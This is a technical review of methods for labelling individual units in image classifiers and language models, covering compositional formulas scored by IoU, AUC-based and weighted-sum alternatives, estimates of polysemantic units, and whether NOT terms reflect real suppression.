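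The condition also helps explain why the gains shrink. As the score rises, the next concept needs a higher ratio of hits to false alarms to improve it. At a score of 0.099, that ratio is about one hit for every ten false alarms. Mu and Andreas note that the levelling off agrees with Fong and Vedaldi's earlier finding that few units detect more than ten concepts. That may be right, but scores would level off even for a unit that responded weakly to fifty concepts.

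The concepts added for unit 106 were not weak. The new score lies between the old score and the ratio of the pixels they add to the intersection to the pixels they add to the union. Together, "pitch" and "volleyball court" raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.12, so their joint ratio must be above 0.12, more than twice the 0.05 they had to exceed to raise the score at all.

Adding an AND NOT term raises the score if the ratio of lost hits to removed false alarms is below the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.06, the term must lose fewer than 6 hits for every 100 false alarms it removes.

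### Five other measures

La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially, and they recommend reading it together with five other measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | Share of the formula's pixels on which the unit fires |
| Activation coverage | Share of the unit's firing pixels on which the formula holds |
| Sample coverage | Among images that contain something matching the formula, the share where the unit fires on it |
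| Explanation coverage | Among images where the unit fires, the share where it fires on something matching the formula |
| Label masking | Cosine similarity between the unit's activations on the full image and on a version that shows only what matches the formula |

They compared single labels with three-concept formulas in five settings. Three of these are networks trained on Places, one is a ResNet-18 trained on the object photographs of ImageNet, and one uses Pascal, a probing dataset that in this case has no scene labels. Each cell shows the average for single labels, then for formulas:

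| Measure | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | Pascal labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.09 |
| Detection accuracy | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.12 → 0.12 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Activation coverage | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.23 → 0.19 |
| Sample coverage | 0.58 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.28 | 0.25 → 0.22 |
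| Explanation coverage | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.05 → 0.09 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| Label masking | 0.62 → 0.57 | 0.27 → 0.23 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.37 → 0.32 | 0.28 → 0.26 |

IoU is the only measure that improves in every setting. Sample coverage gets worse in every setting, as we would expect if the search adds weak terms. Most of the formulas join their concepts with OR, so they match more images, and the unit fails to activate on a larger share of them. Label masking scores also fall in four of the five settings. Single labels may have an unfair advantage on this measure because many are scene labels, which cover the whole picture and leave nothing to hide.

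The low coverage is more worrying than the small changes. In the main ResNet-18, the average formula holds on only 15% of the pixels where its unit fires. In 86% of the images where the unit fires, none of the pixels where it fires match the formula. Units vary a lot around these averages, but a typical three-concept formula leaves out most of a unit's strongest activations.

It may seem odd that IoU rises by more than half in the main ResNet-18 while the other measures barely move. For any one unit, detection accuracy d and activation coverage a determine the IoU exactly:

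$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{a} - 1$$

If either measure is low, the IoU is low too. A very wide label with d = 0.05 and a = 0.40 scores 0.047, while a formula with d = a = 0.15 scores 0.081. So formulas can raise the average IoU by bringing the two measures closer together, even if neither average rises. This must be what happened in AlexNet, where both averages fell and IoU still rose. The spread between units also shrank. In the main ResNet-18, the standard deviation of activation coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.10.

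La Rosa and colleagues attribute the higher IoU to the degenerate effect of longer formulas. The formula above allows a slightly more favorable reading, in which the search replaces labels that are much too broad or too narrow with descriptions of about the right size. That is still an improvement, though a smaller one than "68% better" suggests.

### Ranking pictures instead of matching outlines

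Bykov and colleagues' method, INVERT, builds formulas with a similar beam search but scores them differently. It averages each activation map into one number per picture, so it doesn't need a cut-off or outlines. It then pairs every picture that matches the formula with every picture that doesn't. The score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the share of pairs in which the unit is more active on the matching picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

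The researchers ran both methods on the last layer of the Places ResNet-18 and computed both scores for each:

| Maximum length | IoU search: IoU | IoU search: AUC | AUC search: IoU | AUC search: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.837 | 0.006 | 0.896 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.831 | 0.002 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.818 | 0.003 | 0.998 |

The AUC of 0.818 for formulas chosen by IoU means that a picture that matches the formula activates the unit more than one that doesn't in about 82% of pairs. These formulas therefore pick out the right pictures better than an IoU of 0.085 would suggest, and much of the poor overlap must come from where the unit fires within a picture. However, the AUC falls slightly as the formulas get longer, because the extra concepts bring in pictures to which the unit responds less strongly.

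When the search maximises AUC instead, the scores are almost perfect and the overlap nearly disappears. AUC takes no account of how many pictures a formula covers. A formula that matches a handful of strongly activating pictures can score close to 1 even if it misses almost everything else that activates the unit. Bykov and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum share of pictures that the formula must match. For unit 88 of an ImageNet classifier, the results were:

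| Formula | Share of pictures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

All three are reasonable descriptions of the unit, and AUC can't determine how broad the description should be. AUC also failed the label-corruption tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, which IoU passed.

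In individual cases, though, the ranking method can give the more plausible label. For unit 269 of the Places network, the labels with the highest IoU include "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", while those with the highest AUC include "throne room", "indoor apse" and "fur". Bykov and colleagues found that the AUC labels fit the pictures that activate the unit most much better. They also tested both methods on the output units of an ImageNet ResNet-18, where the correct label is the class the unit stands for. INVERT found the right class for 73% of the units and Network Dissection for 19%. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because these units give one number per picture and the masks came from bounding boxes. On two segmentation models, whose outputs are maps, both methods were right at least 95% of the time.

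AUC also has the advantage of a standard significance test, the Mann–Whitney test. Bykov and colleagues point out that a label with a low IoU score may fit only by chance, and the test checks for this directly. But its p-value assumes that someone chose the concept in advance. A search that keeps the best of many thousands of candidates will find some with low p-values by luck.

### Weighted concepts

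IoU also ignores how strongly a unit fires. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, replace the logical formula with a weighted sum. The explanation predicts the unit's activation on a picture x as

$$s(x) = w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + w_2 P(c_2 \mid x) + \dots$$

where P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present. For unit 136 of an ImageNet ResNet-50, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The unit also responds to dogs, but more weakly, and explanations based only on its highest activations miss this.

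Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights on 70% of the probing images, use another 10% to choose the number of concepts, and compute the final score on the remaining 20%. They add a concept to the sum only if it raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02 on that second set, whereas beam search on IoU accepts any concept that raises the score, however slightly. They allow up to ten concepts, but their explanations for the last layer of the Places ResNet-18 use fewer than five on average.

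To score an explanation, the researchers use a separate image-text model to estimate how likely each concept is to appear in the held-out pictures, then correlate the predicted activations with the real ones. On the Places ResNet-18, the single labels from Network Dissection had an average correlation of 0.20. Weighted sums of dataset labels reached 0.34, and weighted sums of concepts detected by another image-text model reached 0.44. When a different model was used for scoring, all three correlations were lower (0.16, 0.28 and 0.32), but their order was the same.

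This comparison favours weighted sums, because Oikarinen and Weng fit them to the whole range of activations, while Network Dissection tries to describe only the top 0.5%. The methods also draw on different lists of concepts. Oikarinen and Weng argue that weighted sums are better than logical formulas because they suit graded activations and are much faster to find. However, their results do not include Mu and Andreas's formulas, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the weights and how much from using several concepts.

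Covering a unit's whole range of activations matters because a formula that perfectly matched the highest ones could still miss most of what the unit contributes. When the researchers switched off the units of a ResNet-50 one at a time, the 100 pictures out of 50,000 that activated a unit most accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect on the network's predictions.

Weighted sums don't solve this either. In another test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's output changed. On a scale where always predicting the unit's average activation scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, single labels scored 0.017 and the best weighted sums scored 0.073. They think a large part of the difficulty is that many units have no simple explanation.

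### No test on new images

Mu and Andreas choose each formula and compute its IoU on the same images, so the 0.099 includes any gain from chance matches. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend finding an explanation on one set of data and evaluating it on another, and Oikarinen and Weng do this for weighted sums.

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests an explanation by using a text-to-image model to generate new images of what it describes, then measuring whether they activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do. On the second-to-last layer of the ImageNet ResNet-18, INVERT's explanations reached an AUC of 0.93. But Kopf and colleagues limited INVERT to one concept and did not test Mu and Andreas's formulas. None of these studies scores formulas of several concepts on images that the search had not used.

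Longer formulas are more likely to overfit. The search tries many formulas in each round, and some concepts appear in few images, so a concept can easily match part of a unit's mask by chance. An increase like unit 106's, from 0.05 to 0.12, would probably hold on new images. The gain from going from three concepts to ten is more doubtful, because each extra concept adds only about 0.002 to the average score.

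## What formulas reveal about units that respond to several things

A single label names only one of the things a polysemantic unit fires for. A formula of ten concepts can include the others, so it should give some idea of how common such units are. Mu and Andreas randomly chose 128 of the 512 units in ResNet-18's last convolutional layer and inspected them along with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 of the units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, and that the other 40 (31%) fired for at least some concepts unrelated to the rest.

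They divided the 88 meaningful units into three groups:

| Kind of unit | Units | Share of all 128 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related words | 50 | 39% | sink OR toilet OR bathtub |
| Unrelated words, but a shared visual pattern | 28 | 22% | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| Narrower version of a concept | 10 | 8% | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% | operating rooms, castles and bathrooms |

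The concepts in "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" are clearly related. The link is less obvious in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", the formula for a unit that Mu and Andreas identified as a detector of vertical rails. The annotations have no concept for vertical rails, so the search could only combine things that tend to have them. Nobody has found a similar link between operating rooms, castles and bathrooms, which all activate unit 314.

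The 31% is rough, because with a sample of this size the share in the whole layer could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower. One unrelated concept out of ten is also enough for a unit to count as polysemantic. The search accepts any concept that raises the IoU, however slightly, so some of the ten may be there by accident. If each of the nine concepts after the first had a 4% chance of being unrelated and added by accident, about 31% of the formulas would contain at least one such concept, even if no unit were really polysemantic.

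### What an OR of unrelated words can mean

For 68 of the 128 units, at least some words in the formula don't obviously belong together. Mu and Andreas saw a common pattern in the pictures for 28 of these units and none for the other 40, which puts the polysemantic share at 31%. If they had missed all 28 patterns, the share would have been 53%. If half of the 40 have a pattern they missed, the true share is about 16%.

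An OR of unrelated words has at least three possible explanations. The unit may be polysemantic and respond to each thing separately. It may respond to one pattern that the vocabulary has no word for, as with the vertical rails. Or one of the words may be a weak term that the search added because it often occurs in the same pictures as something the unit does respond to. The formula and its IoU look the same in all three cases.

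It takes other evidence to tell them apart. The cheapest check is to see where in a picture the unit fires. A rails detector should fire on the bars of a cradle and not on the blanket, although a 7 by 7 activation map is too coarse to show this when the cradle is small. New pictures allow a stricter test, because the three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | The listed thing without the suspected pattern | The suspected pattern without any listed thing | The listed thing without its usual surroundings |
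|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic unit | fires | does not fire | fires |
| Pattern missing from the vocabulary | does not fire | fires | fires if the pattern is visible |
| Weak term | rarely fires | no prediction | rarely fires |

For the rails unit, the first column could contain a cradle with solid sides and the second a picket fence. If the unit fires for the fence but not the cradle, it almost certainly detects rails.

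The last column gives the test for weak terms, which often needs no new pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unit fires on 20% of all fire-escape pixels and 7% of all autobus pixels. Both rates are far above its overall rate of 0.5%, so both words raise the score. But if the rate for buses drops to 0.5% in pictures with no fire escape, the unit was responding to the street behind the bus. Repeating the search on a different half of the dataset would also help, since a word that entered the formula by chance is unlikely to appear again.

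Passing every test for separate responses doesn't fully prove that a unit is polysemantic. The unit may still respond to a common pattern that no one has thought of, so any count of polysemantic units depends partly on how many such patterns the inspectors missed.

### Five formulas for each unit

Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. A unit that fires strongly for streets might fire weakly for something else, and a formula for only the highest activations would not show this. La Rosa and colleagues therefore split each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for a separate formula for each.

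They set the boundaries with K-Means, an algorithm that sorts numbers into groups so that each number lies close to its group's average. It runs on all of a unit's non-zero activations across the probing dataset. The lowest and highest values in each group become the limits τ₁ and τ₂ of an activation range, and the mask for that range keeps only the positions x whose activation a(x) falls between them:

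$$M_{[\tau_1,\tau_2]}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_1 \le a(x) \le \tau_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As before, beam search looks for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU, but now it runs once for each range. With 10 or 15 ranges instead of five, fewer than about 30% of the labels were new, and the scores were slightly lower on average.

La Rosa and colleagues preferred clustering to fixed percentiles because they wanted all the activations for one concept, such as a car, to fall in the same range. K-Means can't guarantee this, because it uses only the activation values and not the pictures. If a unit responds to cars with values from 2 to 6 and K-Means draws a boundary at 4, its activations for cars are split between two ranges. The researchers acknowledge that the labels depend heavily on where the boundaries lie.

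To test whether the lower activations matter, they masked one activation range at a time and counted how often the classifier changed its prediction. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, along with the formulas' average IoU and activation coverage (here, the share of the range's positions where the formula holds).

| Activation range | IoU | Activation coverage | Predictions changed by masking |
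|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 13.8% |

La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses activations of all strengths, and the last column supports this. But masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions, almost as many as masking all of range 5, which also includes many weaker activations. So, relative to their number, the strongest activations influence predictions far more than the rest.

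Going by the IoU column, the formulas seem to fit best in the lowest range, which is surprising because one would expect a unit's output to mean the least there.

### Default formulas and untrained networks

La Rosa and colleagues found that most formulas for the lowest ranges were lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or colours mixed with something very common, such as "black OR blue OR sky". A few of these formulas recurred across the whole layer. If the units were colour detectors, it would be odd for so many to detect the same few colours.

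When the researchers then ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are random, every range of every unit got formulas of this kind. They call these formulas default labels, because the search returns them when the activations carry no particular information about the labelled concepts.

The arithmetic of IoU explains why. Suppose an activation range covers a share q of all pixels and a formula covers a share f, and the two are unrelated. They then overlap on a share qf of the pixels, and the expected score is

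$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{qf}{q + f - qf}$$

This value rises with f, whatever q is. When the activations are unrelated to every concept, the highest-scoring formula is the one that covers the most pixels. Every pixel in the dataset has a colour label, so few formulas score higher than an OR of three common colours.

The same expression shows that a high score can mean very little. If a range covers a third of all pixels, three colours that together cover half of the dataset will score 0.25 by chance, close to the 0.27 in the table. For the top 0.5% of activations, the expected chance score can't exceed 0.005, so the average of 0.08 for three-concept formulas is at least 16 times the chance score, which makes the lowest-scoring formulas the most informative about the units.

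In ResNet-18, 93% of the 128 units that La Rosa and colleagues examined had a default formula in the lowest activation range, 37% had one in the second, and almost none had one in the other three. They repeated the count in a layer of DenseNet-161 whose activations can be negative. Default formulas were most common there in the middle range (95%), which contains the values closest to zero, and rare in the lowest and highest ranges (5% each). Default formulas are therefore associated with activations near zero rather than low activations in general.

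A range with a default formula may still be useful, since masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions. La Rosa and colleagues leave open whether the units fail to recognise anything specific there or ignore what they detect. The random filters in an untrained network still react to brightness and colour, so some of their match with colour labels may be real, even though training did not produce it.

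Few studies of formulas include a control like this one, and the problem it guards against is widespread. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard analysis of the time, found brain regions that seemed to respond. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular interpretability methods also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. They recommend testing every finding against an explicit alternative. When people inspect formulas by eye, researchers could do this by mixing in formulas made of randomly drawn concepts, without telling the inspectors, and measuring how often they see a meaningful pattern where there is none.

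### More specific formulas at higher activations

Above the default ranges, the formulas usually become more specific as the activation rises. Lower ranges generally match broad concepts such as "building" and "sky", while higher ones match more complex objects. For example, unit 455 of ResNet-18 responds to streets, and its formulas describe streets in narrower contexts as the ranges get higher. La Rosa and colleagues call this pattern progressive specialisation and observed it in layers with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

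They also noticed that the lower activations tend to lie around the objects that the higher activations pick out. Some of this may come from enlarging the 7 by 7 activation map, because interpolation surrounds every peak with a ring of intermediate values, regardless of what the image shows there. Around a car, the ring will mostly contain road and buildings, so the middle ranges would match "road" and "building" even if the unit responded only to cars. Clustering the activations before enlarging the map would show how much of the effect remains.

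Other units match unrelated concepts in different activation ranges. Unit 368 matches windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third. To see how common this is, La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 randomly chosen units, as Mu and Andreas had done, but counted a unit as non-polysemantic only if the formulas for all its ranges were related. About 85% of the units were polysemantic by this standard.

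The share of polysemantic units rose from 31% to 85%. A large increase was to be expected, because each unit now has five formulas instead of one, and a single mismatch is enough to count it as polysemantic. If each range had a 31% chance of containing something unrelated, independently of the others, the share would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the new formulas are shorter, the ranges of one unit are hardly independent, and the inspectors also had to compare formulas across ranges. Still, the stricter test alone could account for most of the difference.

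How the inspectors treated the colour formulas also matters. Because 93% of units have a default formula in the lowest range, hardly more than 7% could have passed if the inspectors had counted every default as an unrelated concept. About 15% passed, so they must have accepted at least some of the defaults.

La Rosa and colleagues say that the evaluation is subjective and that readers should take the numbers only as an indication. Mu and Andreas's 31% also depends on a person's sense of what belongs together, and people could easily disagree about a unit like 368. A generous inspector might accept windmills and amusement parks as one visual pattern, because windmills and Ferris wheels are both large wheels with spokes, usually seen against the sky, but the closet would be harder to explain.

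### The case that most units have one job

For several years, most interpretability researchers considered polysemantic units normal. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. In the best-known example, one unit in Inception v1, an early image classifier, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few units stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Many researchers therefore stopped studying units directly and turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as many rarely active features.

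In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. He had helped discover some of the classic examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now believes that the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. As in the vertical rails example, this explanation replaces two unrelated words with a single pattern that neither word describes.

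Most of the numbers in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* come from language models, including preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. He counts each unit's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% have two related jobs. About 2–4% are not yet understood. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that these percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single thing.

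In the original Inception v1, almost no unit in the last layer was easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. When he trained smaller versions, the units covered broader concepts, so that one unit might respond to many kinds of car. Superposition would predict that the units start to combine unrelated things, but they did not.

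Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit extends to neighbouring concepts during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This is another possible explanation for an OR of seemingly unrelated words. The two terms in "iy OR do it yourself" have no pattern in common, and a reader can see how they are related only by knowing the unit's history or thinking of "diy".

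### Looking at what a unit does to the output

The formulas, like most of the older evidence, concern the inputs that make a unit fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, studied the unit's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Each unit in a language model has one fixed output vector. When the unit fires, the model multiplies this vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a unit as a steering vector whose use depends on the context.

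In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined which concepts these vectors add, and tested their hypotheses by switching units off or moving the units' outputs to other layers. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

In one of their examples, a unit in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool's name is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the unit adds the word "John". A formula over inputs, however, would be something like "password cracker OR Gospel", and any inspector would call the unit polysemantic. An automated description of when the unit fires doesn't mention "John".

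Cammarata describes a similar case, a unit for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions. It often detected that the next word would be "boat", but the analysis tool did not show this because it used only the preceding text.

We need to know about both the software and the Gospel to predict when the John unit will fire, but only about "John" to predict its effect on the output. Whether it has one function or two therefore depends on which we are predicting. Shone and Dunlap's test is also easier to pass than Mu and Andreas's, because a unit can respond to any number of unrelated things as long as it adds the same concept each time.

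In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues combine the two views. They trace which earlier units drive a unit and which later units use its output, and group these patterns into modes. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most units have either a single mode or one mode with far more influence than the others. They accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic, such as a unit for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado". Even this pairing may not be arbitrary, since both words end in "ado".

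They also found that most of a unit's influence comes from the top 3% of its activations and the bottom 3%, where the values are strongly negative. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

Other models seem to depend more on weak activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its units active on each token, and the smallest 37.9%. The number of active units rose with size, from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. This is consistent with the claim that each unit has one job, but makes it less useful, because a reader would have to follow hundreds of thousands of units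 to account for one token.

Independent researchers have not yet checked the 90% figure, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to do so. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. According to Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Image classifiers also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the units of AlexNet, an older network, with principal components, which are the directions in which the activations of all units together vary the most. The principal components gave a more complete account of the network and were easier for people to understand.

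### How far the figures conflict

The estimates range from 1% to 85%, but they measure quite different things:

| Result | Network | What the researchers looked at | What counts against a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% of units | ResNet-18 | The top 0.5% of activations | Any unrelated concept in a formula of up to ten |
| About 85% of units | ResNet-18 | All non-zero activations, in five ranges | Any unrelated concept in five formulas of up to three |
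| About 10% of poles | Qwen3-32B | Positive and negative activations separately | More than one main job, or no clear job |
| About 1% of cases or fewer | Language models | The concepts a unit adds to the output | Two unrelated concepts at once |

The low figures come from recent language models and the high ones from a small image classifier, so all four could be correct. Cammarata's account of Inception v1 also suggests that older image classifiers would have messy units, though he attributes the mess to faults in the architecture and weak tools rather than to superposition. ResNet-18 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it has shortcut connections between layers, which its designers introduced to help deep networks learn, and so should already be free of some of the faults he describes.

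Counting poles separately also lowers the share of mixed units, because a unit that responds positively to one thing and negatively to something unrelated counts as two unmixed poles. But this can't explain the difference from ResNet-18, because ReLU leaves its units with no negative activations.

The clearest factual disagreement is over weak activations. Cammarata finds that they mostly come from related things. The Titanic unit, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. La Rosa and colleagues found unrelated things in different activation ranges of the same unit, such as windmills and closets in unit 368. If Cammarata's description also holds for image classifiers, many of La Rosa and colleagues' 85% must have connections that the inspectors missed.

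The number of meanings researchers find in a unit also depends on how finely they divide its behaviour. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that breaks the behaviour of a language-model unit into small conditions, clusters them by meaning and explains each cluster separately. It can split one unit into a cluster for causes and another for prepositions. Someone looking for a single function might see one of these as an offshoot of the other. Tigges and colleagues likewise note that, in their own field, whether a unit counts as polysemantic can depend on what one accepts as a single concept.

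Recursive generalisation makes this choice especially difficult. If a chain of associations is enough to make two things related, then almost any two things are related, and a patient inspector could find a link between the things that nearly every unit responds to. The explanation therefore needs to predict something the inspector has not yet seen. For "iy" and "do it yourself", it predicts that the unit also fires for "diy", and that earlier in training it fired for "diy" but not for the full phrase.

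The 40 polysemantic units in Mu and Andreas's sample would be a good place to look for missed connections. If Cammarata's figure of 10% mixed units applied to ResNet-18, only about 13 of the 128 units would be mixed, so about 27 of the 40 would need to have a connection that Mu and Andreas missed. For each of these, someone would need to propose the missing pattern and check that the unit fires for new pictures that contain it but none of the things in the formula.

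## What NOT means in a formula

Mu and Andreas's formula for unit 483, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", can be read descriptively or causally. The descriptive reading is that the unit's strongest activations rarely fall on blue water. The causal reading is that blue lowers the activation, so the unit would respond less to a river if someone turned its water blue. Beam search can support only the descriptive reading, because it compares masks on existing photographs without altering the photographs themselves. NOT is easy to read causally, but Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof.

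Even the descriptive claim is weaker than it sounds, because an AND NOT term can raise the IoU while excluding some pixels where the unit fires. When the formula is just "water", with an IoU of 0.14, adding "AND NOT blue" raises the IoU as long as the unit fires on fewer than about 12% of blue water pixels. The unit fires on only 0.5% of pixels overall, so it could fire on blue water more than 20 times as often as on an average pixel and still get "AND NOT blue" in its formula.

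The difference between blue water and other water could also be small. An IoU of 0.14 means that the unit fires on at least 14% of all water pixels, so a rate just under 12% on blue water would be enough for the formula to exclude it. The real difference is probably much larger, since the search chose blue from more than a thousand concepts, but the formula doesn't show how large.

### Two units with the same formula

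In photographs, blue water is often open sea or a lake under a clear sky, while water under trees tends to look green or brown. A unit could therefore avoid blue water without responding to colour at all. Take two invented units, where each concept counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

- Unit A computes 3 × water − 2 × blue.
- Unit B computes water + 2 × shade.

Both then apply ReLU, and a pixel belongs to the mask if the result is above 2.

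| Pixel | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Shaded water, not blue | 3 | 3 |
| Open water, blue | 1 | 1 |
| Clear sky | 0 (−2 before ReLU) | 0 |
| Shaded water, recoloured blue | 1 | 3 |

If the probing dataset contains only the first three kinds of pixel, the units have identical masks, and "water AND NOT blue" fits both perfectly, even though blue suppresses only unit A. Adding the recoloured water to the dataset would reveal the difference.

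The sky row shows how the method discards evidence of suppression. Blue lowers unit A to −2, but ReLU turns this into 0, the same value unit B gives for a pixel that doesn't affect it. Removing ReLU wouldn't help, because the mask would still keep only the highest activations.

A concept can also suppress a unit without appearing in its formula. Suppose a unit fires for the snouts of one breed of dog, and the snouts of another breed suppress it. No pixel belongs to both dogs, so adding "AND NOT" the other breed doesn't change which pixels the formula matches. The algorithm in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* discards such combinations as redundant.

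### How a network can implement suppression

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give the causal reading a precise form. A unit j encodes the absence of a concept in an input x if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation:

$$f_j([x, C = 1]) < f_j([x, C = 0])$$

Here f_j is the unit's activation, C = 1 means the concept is present, and C = 0 means it is absent. The rest of the input stays the same, whereas a formula's score comes from comparing different pixels in different pictures. The definition also applies to one input at a time, so a unit may encode an absence in some pictures and not in others.

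Real pictures can only approximate this comparison, because taking something out of a photograph means putting something else in its place, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. This is especially clear for colours: water that isn't blue has to be some other colour, so whether blue lowers unit 483's activation may depend on whether the alternative is green or grey.

To implement an encoded absence, a network needs a negative weight from a unit in the previous layer that detects the concept, and a source of positive input. Without the positive input, the unit encoding the absence would output 0 after ReLU whether or not the concept was there. The positive input can come from another concept, as water does for unit A, from an average over the previous layer, or from the unit's bias, a constant that the network adds to every input.

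Networks can learn this arrangement on their own. Hesse and colleagues trained a two-layer network to separate images that contain a green pixel from images that don't. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. Training gave the "no green" output a positive weight from a channel that reacts to red and blue and a negative weight from one that reacts to green. The output's average activation was 0.22 on images without green, and it fell to −0.11 when the researchers added a green pixel.

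The opposite output, for "green", also learned to respond less when there were red pixels, although red pixels gave no information about the right answer. So a network can encode the absence of a concept even when doing so doesn't help it.

### Inserting the excluded concept

Hesse and colleagues then tested whether the concepts after NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas suppress units in real classifiers. In networks trained on ImageNet, they examined every channel in the last layer before the classifier. For each channel, they took the 100 validation images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the channel's activation again, averaged over all positions in the image.

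They compared several kinds of patch. Random patches served as a control, because any patch hides part of the picture and creates unnatural edges. The least-activating patches came from a sliding-window search for the image regions with the lowest activation for that channel. For channels whose formula contained a NOT, the researchers also inserted patches showing the excluded concept. The table shows the mean activation afterwards:

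| Channels | Inserted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| All | Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| All | Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| All | Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| With a NOT in the formula | Random | 2.53 | 0.15 |
| With a NOT in the formula | Excluded concept | 2.51 | 0.15 |

The least-activating patches removed about two-thirds of the activation in VGG19 and more than four-fifths in ResNet-50, so a patch in a corner can have a large effect. The excluded concepts lowered the activation by only 0.02 more than random patches in VGG19 and made no measurable difference in ResNet-50. NOT terms therefore do not, in general, identify concepts that suppress a unit. This counts against a remark by La Rosa and Gilpin that AND NOT captures "encoded absence", at least in the causal sense that Hesse and colleagues give the term. (The averages could still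 hide a few NOT terms that do name a suppressing concept.)

The test doesn't refute the descriptive claim. "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" excludes pixels that are both water and blue, but the patch goes into a corner, which may be nowhere near the water. A unit that prefers green rivers can still respond to a river in the middle of a picture when one corner turns blue. If the descriptive claim is true, we should expect a result like this one. A unit that rarely fires on the excluded concept also rarely fires on a random patch, so both patches should lower the average by about the same amount.

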